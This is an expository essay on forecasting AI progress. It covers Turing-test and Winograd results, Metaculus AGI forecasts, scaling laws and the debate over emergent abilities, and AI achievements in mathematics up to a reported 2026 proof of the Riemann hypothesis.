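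Davis and Morgenstern wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with three colleagues (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). It describes the schemas as sentences that "seem to require" commonsense knowledge, a more guarded claim than the one in 2012. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* says more directly that a program can exploit weaknesses in the challenge, as in the Turing test, without having human-level intelligence. Researchers have suggested asking for an explanation along with each answer. But writing good explanations to choose from is laborious, and marking free answers requires a human judge, which Levesque wanted to avoid.

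The models had learned something. Resolving these pronouns was a real problem for fifty years, and later language models handle sentences about councils and protests as easily as sentences about luggage. But a high score did not show general understanding. RoBERTa could not hold a conversation, and when the WinoGrande sentences first appeared, it scored about 79% on them, against 94% for people. Later models have passed 90% on WinoGrande as well, so this condition has been met by any reasonable reading, but meeting it turned out to be little evidence that a model could meet the other three.

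### Turing tests with current models

The Loebner finals were much harder than a casual chat. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from 2023, four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes in each of four rounds, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. No program ever did, and the organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest. The post argues that this test is the hardest of the Metaculus question's four conditions because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge who can keep pressing on a weak point. A commercial chatbot would also give itself away by knowing Norway's exact population or refusing a request that a person would laugh at, so developers would probably have to adapt a system for the contest.

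Chance also affects the result. A machine that no judge could tell from a person would fool each judge with probability ½, and at least two out of four with probability 11/16, or 69%, so it would miss the medal in nearly a third of contests. The Metaculus condition requires a machine to pass "reliably", and testing that would take many judges, more than a single contest could supply.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a larger but less demanding experiment and first released the results in March 2025. Students and paid online participants held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then said which they thought was the person. Some of the models were instructed to play a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When the models had these instructions, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human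 73% of the time, significantly more often than the real human, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. They picked GPT-4.5 without the character instructions only 36% of the time.

The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports that three systems passed as human at least 50% of the time when suitably prompted. The researchers question how well the test measures intelligence, and the results for their comparison systems support that doubt. Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from 1966, passed as human 23% of the time, while GPT-4o, a far more capable program, managed 21% when it wasn't told to play a character. Interrogators were evidently judging whether a stranger sounded like a person, and a model's knowledge could even count against it.

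Even when GPT-4.5 played no character, interrogators' success rate stayed below the 70% in Turing's forecast. In a forum discussion of the result, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, one participant accepted that Turing's prediction had come true a quarter-century late, while another still preferred Metaculus's stricter test. Both positions are reasonable. A five-minute conversation with a student is weak evidence of how a model would do in 25 minutes with an expert, and nobody has repeated the Loebner format with current models.

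Metaculus forecasters also saw a large difference. In October 2025, Metaculus (2022) showed a median forecast of May 2029 for a machine passing a long Turing test with informed, adversarial judges. A smaller group of 41 forecasters expected AGI about 1.3 years after a machine passed the "silver" test. Based on that estimate, anyone who counted the March 2025 result as passing the silver test would have expected AGI by the summer of 2026.

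### The dates and their revisions

Metaculus has a second, stricter question, on the first "general AI system". Its Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio files as well as text, according to the wording copied on Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions when connected to suitable robot hardware. It must average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the programming benchmark APPS on the first attempt. Longterm Wiki summarises a February 2025 analysis that found AI systems closest to meeting the language and reasoning conditions and further behind in robotics and coding.

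The table below gives the medians, with the range covering the middle half of the probability in brackets where a copy of the page shows it. The 2021 figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021).

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| February 2021 | 2036 | – | Astral Codex Ten |
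| About 2022 | October 2042 | – | The Decoder |
| About 2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | – | Mid-2030 (2026 to 2039) | Longterm Wiki |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (Dec 2025 to May 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (Jan 2026 to June 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | June 2033 (Oct 2028 to June 2045) | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
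| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (Nov 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (Sept 2026 to Nov 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to Oct 2036) | Metaculus |

Sarma and colleagues say the forecasts for both questions moved from fifty years away to five. Five years is about right for the stricter question in early 2025, but the forecast for the weaker one was less than two years away that summer. The forecasts also moved less smoothly than their summary suggests. The median date for the weaker question moved later between 2021 and 2022, then almost seventeen years earlier over the following year. It moved sixteen months later between August 2025 and July 2026, then nearly a year earlier in the three months to October.

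### Why the date receded

The median would have moved later even if the forecasters had learned only that the system had not yet appeared. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell on days that had passed by 26 July 2026, eleven months later. Half of the remaining 64% is 32%, so the new median would be the old 68% mark, in July 2029. A smoother distribution would put it some months earlier. The actual median was August 2028, so the forecasters had probably become more optimistic about AI over the year, even though their median date moved later.

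The passage of time explains less of the change in the stricter question, whose median moved from mid-2030 to June 2033 between February and November 2025. If forecasters had given a 10% chance that AGI would arrive in those months, ruling out those dates would have moved the median by less than two years.

The wording makes the weaker question hard to settle. Its median was once 18 October 2025, a date that passed with the question still open. A trader on the betting page *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against 2025 because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified system" requirement. But these conditions go back to 2020, when forecasters were bringing their dates forward, so the conditions alone can't explain a reversal. At most, forecasters read them more carefully as the date came closer.

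Having no one to run the test has a similar effect. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) ended as "Ambiguous" about a month after it opened because the contest had stopped. An AI company has little commercial reason to run a model for 100 hours on a 1984 Atari game or to count the SAT papers in its training data. But it could still settle the weaker question without a contest by making a credible public statement.

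A change in who forecasts is harder to rule out. The number of forecasters rose from 1,674 in August 2025 to about 1,800 in July 2026. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the hundred or so newcomers could have accounted for most of the weight behind the median if they were also the latest to answer. The site's record of people's reasons is little help. In October 2025 the top-voted factor on Anthony's question was a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes, followed by a joke about an AI enrolling at art school in Vienna, with 22. The more serious suggestions had one vote or none.

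Real doubt about capability fits the timing best, because the forecast dates for two questions with quite different conditions moved later together in 2025 and earlier together in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Forecasters may be reacting more to the words "general AI" in both titles than to the conditions about the car or the Atari game. Even then, their dates would reflect a changed view of AI, though a vaguer one.

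The newest median for the weaker question is hard to interpret because at least a quarter of the forecast's probability fell on dates that had already passed. On 26 October 2026, the lower quartile was 23 September. Some of this may come from out-of-date forecasts. It may also be deliberate, since a later verdict can count from the day a system was first described, and a forecaster may think a qualifying system already exists. For someone sure that none does, excluding the past dates moves the median to the autumn of 2028. The stricter question doesn't have this problem because its lower quartile was in March 2028. Its median still came forward by almost two years between July and October, which is better evidence that people forecasting at the end of 2026 expected faster progress than those who had answered in the summer.

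## Abilities that appear with scale: can their arrival be predicted?

Metaculus forecasters have to wait for other people to announce new systems, but developers of language models can train a series of small models, measure how performance improves as the models grow, and extend the trend to a model they have not built yet. This works well for predicting a model's prediction error but much less reliably for the abilities users care about. Researchers have argued about why since 2022.

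### How prediction error falls

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this loss over a large body of text. An average loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2.2, or about 11%, and a loss of 2.0 corresponds to about 14%.

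In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a regular curve, over many orders of magnitude, as developers use more computation, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The most common formula is one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to results from small models. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer can also work out the lowest loss that can be reached with a given amount of computation. Each further increase in computation lowers the loss by less. If the loss above E is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is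 the computation, a tenfold increase in C removes only about 11% of that excess.

The formula's constants are hard to estimate. Kaplan's group concluded that developers should enlarge models much faster than their training data, while Hoffmann's concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that Kaplan's advice left early language models with too little training. They also fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million. They saw no law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. They warn that small errors compound when a forecaster extends the curve a long way.

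### Near chance, then a jump

Even with an accurate forecast of a model's loss, forecasters can't tell whether the model will be able to add numbers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of cases in which performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose well above it. The paper called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

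One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score jumped at the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. In Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, is another example. On mathematical word problems, it was no better than asking for the answer directly until models were trained with about 10²³ operations. A researcher who had tried it only on smaller models would have had good reason to drop it.

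Performance that stays flat as models grow can be mistaken for a limit of the method, as happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but used about eight times the computation, later beat chance, so the earlier models had been too small.

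The scale at which an ability appears also isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues point out that better data can lower it, and Meta's LLaMA models were an example a year later. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less computation. A forecaster who assumed that matching GPT-3's score required a model of its size would have overestimated the necessary size by a factor of about thirteen.

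### The scoring-rule objection

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each symbol right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

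| Accuracy per symbol | Average number of wrong symbols in ten | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The first two columns change gradually, while the last rises sharply. At lower accuracies, the improvement doesn't show up in test scores. A model with a per-symbol accuracy of 0.50 gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. Researchers would see a series of zeros followed by a sudden success, even though the model had been improving all along.

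Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 and related models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong symbols instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement. When they used many more test questions, they found that even the small models beat chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They then deliberately produced jumps in image-recognition models, for example by giving credit only when a model classified several images in a row correctly.

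The formula is a simplification, as they acknowledge, because errors are not independent. A model that forgets to carry a digit may get several symbols wrong at once. For ten-symbol answers, a per-symbol accuracy of 0.80 would give a whole-answer accuracy of 0.80 if the symbols in each answer were always all right or all wrong, but zero if every answer had exactly two mistakes. So per-symbol accuracy can show that progress is under way, but it isn't enough on its own to forecast whole-answer accuracy.

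The objection also doesn't solve the practical problem. Nine correct digits of a ten-digit account number are no use to someone making a payment, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Snell, Wallace and colleagues argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that the measure that matters for policy or business may really be all-or-nothing. Longer tasks make the effect stronger. If a task has a hundred steps that must all succeed, 95% reliability per step gives a success rate of 0.6%, 99% gives 37% and 99.9% gives 90%. A user would experience that rise as the arrival of a new ability, whatever had been happening inside the model.

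### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported cases of emergent abilities were artefacts, not that language models can't have such abilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a later theoretical treatment, proposes a reasonable standard for the other cases. It treats a claim of emergence as stronger when it survives changes in the scoring rule, the selection of questions and the prompt, and when researchers can find a mechanism behind it.

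The best evidence on the scoring rule comes from Du and colleagues, who trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared their test scores with their loss. On eight tests, including WinoGrande, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the word-problem test GSM8K, models stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. The threshold was the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can change by any small amount, and the threshold remained. Snell and colleagues also found that a probability-based score did not remove the jump on MMLU or on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

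The Brier score, one of the continuous measures, needs more caution. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests vanished under this score. Du and colleagues saw it improve even before their threshold, but noted that such improvement need not mean progress on the task. A model that knows nothing and puts all its confidence in one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it learns to give each option 25%, the score falls to 0.75, yet it still can't answer the questions. Smooth improvement in the score can therefore hide a real threshold in ability.

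Other work suggests what a real threshold might be. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard type of language model, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. This is a clear counterexample to the view that sudden gains in ability always result from how tests are scored, although the task is artificial and someone who understood it could calculate the threshold in advance. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once, such as word length and vocabulary. These measures describe the text a small model produces more than what the model can do.

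A model's loss can also fall smoothly while its abilities appear abruptly. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a model learns many separate skills, each suddenly, and that the loss curve looks smooth because there are so many of them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) adopts this account and describes the timing of the jumps as random. If that is right, a developer with a precise forecast of loss can estimate roughly how much a model will learn, but cannot predict which skill it will learn next.

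*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Some researchers also doubt that all of these abilities are new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports the view of Lu and colleagues that they result from memory, knowledge of language and "in-context learning", which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. This matters for dating an ability's arrival, because an ability that depends on the prompt may go unnoticed in an existing model until someone finds the right prompt.

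### Attempts to forecast the jump

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known successful forecast. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own computer code from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth. The method was to let small models try a problem many times, so that even a very low success rate could be measured, and then to fit a power law to the average logarithm of that rate:

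−average(log pass rate) = αC^−k

OpenAI registered the coding predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the group that OpenAI shows in detail and nearly as good for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method requires every small model to solve each problem at least occasionally, so it could not have forecast an ability that those models lacked. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and the amount of computation used to train it, which prevents outsiders from repeating the predictions.

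The same report describes a task on which GPT-4 did better than the trend predicted. The task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed that trend. OpenAI concluded that some capabilities "remain hard to predict".

Another approach uses the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found. If a developer knows that MMLU scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2, it can use a scaling law to calculate the computation needed to reach that loss. But the developer can learn the threshold only from a model that has already crossed it, so this approach can't predict when an ability that no model has yet will appear. The threshold also depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so a figure found for one company's models can't be applied to another's.

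Snell and colleagues tried to solve exactly that problem. They used a model called OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters, which had stayed at or near chance on four tests, and took copies saved at different points in its training. They fine-tuned these on varying amounts of practice material for each test. With practice, copies began to beat chance at a higher loss, meaning earlier in training, and more practice moved that point earlier still. Snell and colleagues described the movement with

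E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

where E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of practice examples, and k, α and C are constants. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave a prediction for models without fine-tuning. Versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters provided the check, and the predictions fell within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests.

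They also measured how far ahead the method worked by using only earlier copies. It succeeded with 4.3 times less computation than the first model with the ability needed on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, and about 2 times less on CommonsenseQA and a grammar test called CoLA. They then turned to APPS, the programming benchmark in Metaculus's stricter question. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems, and they predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on.

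If the largest training runs grow fourfold every year, Snell's best result gives about a year's notice. OpenAI's factor of a thousand equals about five years of growth, since 4⁵ is 1,024, but OpenAI did not predict five years ahead. It trained the small models by the same method as GPT-4 and predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after the large run had begun, so the benefit was cheaper experiments. To get five years' notice, a forecaster would have to treat today's largest models as the small ones and assume that developers will keep the same method for five years.

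### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later research has made it clearer how unusual OpenAI's success was. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, went up and down, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend or jumped. The result could also depend on details of the experiment, since CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one laboratory's models and an irregular one in another's, though both had trained on the same text. Some of the irregularity comes from limited data, and one reading test showed no trend only because the models were too similar in loss. Even so, a forecaster who picks a task and assumes a smooth curve will often be wrong.

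The most promising new method, introduced in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026), gradually makes a test easier until small models can score on it. The hint can be the beginning of a worked solution, the whole solution with some of the words hidden, or a stronger "teacher" model's influence on the choice of each word. In Delphi, a family of models built for scaling research, scores on GSM8K without hints stay near the floor until about 10²² operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upwards scores above 7%.

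They then fit a single S-shaped surface to all the results. Between a floor and a ceiling, accuracy depends on

β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃,

where C is computation and H is the amount of help. Because the two are added together, extra help acts like extra computation, and small models with hints can stand in for large models without them. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

This method used Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of a model trained with 10²³, and came within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error by only one point. Across several model families and three tests (GSM8K, the mathematics competition AIME, and the expert-level questions of Humanity's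 Last Exam), hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. One family had a real score of 12%, for which the standard curve predicted nearly 100% and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

This is a big improvement on the 2024 results, but van Adrichem and colleagues already knew the outcomes when they developed the method. The main comparisons leave out cases in which no model in a family ever succeeded, so they can't show how often the method would predict an ability that fails to appear. The thousandfold forecast also relied on a teacher that was given the full solution. Luck in training greatly affected the forecasts' accuracy. When the researchers used one model at each size instead of averaging several with different random starting points, the mean error of the Delphi forecasts with a teacher rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

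### Abilities from reinforcement learning

All these methods measure progress by size, computation or loss during the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Developers now get much of a model's reasoning ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that habits such as checking an answer and going back to try another route can emerge this way without examples to copy. It also finds that mid-sized models trained with specialised data and reinforcement learning often match or beat far larger ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, links reasoning models' skill at multi-step tasks to reinforcement learning and to search while they answer.

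The older forecasting tools were easier to justify when the later stages of training changed models' abilities less. In 2023 OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback and found about the same average performance on multiple-choice exams. Text-prediction loss was then a fair summary of a model's progress. If two models with the same loss can differ greatly in reasoning, a curve based on loss won't show the difference. Snell and colleagues had already cautioned that their predictions might not transfer to models trained differently.

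The work on hints covers part of this gap, since it includes model families that developers had trained further after the text-prediction stage. But it compares smaller and larger models within each family, and a forecaster would also want to know what happens when a model stays the same size and gets ten times as much reinforcement learning. Van Adrichem and colleagues leave that question, along with long tasks for AI agents, to future work.

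### From a test score to general capability

The successful forecasts all concerned a particular test with a clear scoring rule, and nearly all concerned models from a single family. General capability has no agreed score. The ten-faculty profile that Burnell and colleagues propose might eventually supply one, but several of the faculties still lack good tests, so there are no results from small models to fit a curve to. Hints don't solve this problem, because nobody can write out the worked solution to "learn a new job over six months" and no stronger system exists to act as the teacher.

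Suppose good tests existed and a forecaster gave each of the ten faculties an 80% chance of reaching the human level by 2030. If the faculties were independent, the chance that all ten would reach it would be 0.80¹⁰, or 11%, by the same arithmetic as for the ten symbols. If they always succeeded or failed together, it would be 80%. The real figure depends on how closely the faculties are linked, which a separate scaling law for each would not show. Someone who sees rapid progress on nine faculties may therefore be much too confident about when all ten will reach the human level.

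The evidence also counts against confident sceptics. Word in Context looked out of reach just before a larger model managed it, and forecasters underestimated gains in mathematics. When models score zero on a task today, the next model may succeed or models may keep failing for decades, and researchers can't tell which until they have a method like hinting for that task. A scaling law gives an amount of computation, and converting that into a year requires further assumptions about spending, chips and better training methods. A developer can use these tools to make a useful forecast of how its next model will do on a known test, but the tools can't justify a narrow window for AGI, either near or distant.

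## Mathematics: forecasts against results, 2021 to 2026

Forecasts about AI are easiest to score in mathematics. A contest answer is right or wrong, and since 2021 forecasters have put dates or percentages on several achievements that AI systems then reached. Most of them expected slower progress than occurred. Simon and Newell had made the opposite mistake when they predicted that a computer would produce an important new theorem by 1967, which took about 59 years longer than they expected.

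### Contest problems

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the site Hypermind to predict the best score on MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from school competitions. The best language model at the time solved 6.9%, and a doctoral student in computer science who disliked mathematics had solved 40%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high. Google's model Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022.

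Google had trained Minerva further on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics. The model also attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer, which raised its score from about 34% to 50%. Nobody could have predicted that gain by extrapolating from earlier scores. Google measured the result itself, but the problems and answers are public and other companies' models soon did better, so there is little reason to doubt it.

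The next forecast came from a disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of AI, about whether it would advance gradually or in sudden jumps. In late 2021 they looked for a question on which their views gave different odds, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which the best school students from each country have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of 8.6% from AI experts and 2.3% from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

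In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a system that had scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its solutions, which is weaker evidence, but it published them, so anyone competent can check them. Both systems failed to solve the sixth problem, which was the hardest.

Yudkowsky had given the gold medals twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, a modest shift. Both had thought the medals unlikely, and the superforecasters had nearly ruled them out.

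### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath in 2024 from several hundred unpublished problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Each has an answer that a program can check. According to Epoch AI, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The best FrontierMath score was 2.0% when the survey opened. The median forecast was 40%, close to the result of 40.7%.

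The respondents had some help, because OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its model o3 at about that time, and the organisers later added it to the survey's background figures. They were also unusual, mostly junior AI professionals who followed the subject closely. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. But respondents who gave later dates were slightly more accurate about the test scores, though the difference was not statistically significant. A person can consistently expect rapid gains on tests and a late AGI if they think the tests are a poor measure of general capability.

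Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did much worse. The panel included Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and others' forecasts with 18 months of results. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and most of the panel was less optimistic. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Across all the forecasts Todd reviewed, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less.

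In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, to FrontierMath. The best system at the time solved about 5%, or two or three problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 42 problems out of 43. It then solved the last one, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43. Some correct solutions may have been marked wrong before the correction, so the early scores may have been too low. But if Tier 4 had the same share of errors, those errors could explain less than half of the rise.

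Another reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems, although Epoch holds some back. This matters less because in 2026 AI systems also began to solve problems that nobody had solved before, so the answers could not have been leaked.

### Unsolved problems

In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics in about 2054, according to Todd. The examples were the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had a generally accepted solution when 2026 began. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few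 who predicted the progress that followed, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

AI first solved a well-known problem in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or the equations can break down, for instance by giving an infinite speed.

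According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, OpenAI's agents had resolved a "forced" version, in which an outside force pushes the fluid. The Clay Institute's official problem statement accepts a breakdown under a smooth outside force, so the result could qualify, although many mathematicians care more about the unforced case. Todd wrote in late October that nobody had formally validated OpenAI's solution and that doing so could take several years. On 20 November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown without any force. It depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted, so outsiders could not check the whole argument.

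On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* puts the number of significant results at 706. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all of these formal proofs and confirming that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. That check is useful, but it doesn't establish that each formal statement matches the problem the manuscript is supposed to solve. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs may contain errors. The release probably does contain hundreds of new theorems, but mathematicians have closely examined only a small part of it.

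### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians can extend to every complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. This is equivalent to a claim about prime numbers. A smooth formula gives a good estimate of how many primes there are up to x, and if the hypothesis is true, the error is never larger than some constant times √x log x.

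Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had already tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on 10 August 2026, described the attempt and reported progress on a related problem, increasing the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove obey the hypothesis. Claude had raised that share from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Howlett in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the hypothesis.

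He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note instead of a paper. In the note, he explained that he had chosen the approach, starting from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Claude then supplied key steps and "far outpaced" him near the end. He admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

Checking a proof of this importance usually takes months, but volunteers checked this one in a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how. The proof builds directly only on Mathlib, a public library of mathematics in Lean, which already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had examined. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools then confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.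 Finally, several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so hidden code in the original could not have interfered.

That is about as strong as machine verification gets, and the people who did it were not Alpöge's colleagues. Within a week, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking this version on 26 November and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). At the end of the month, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported some small technical objections but no serious mistake.

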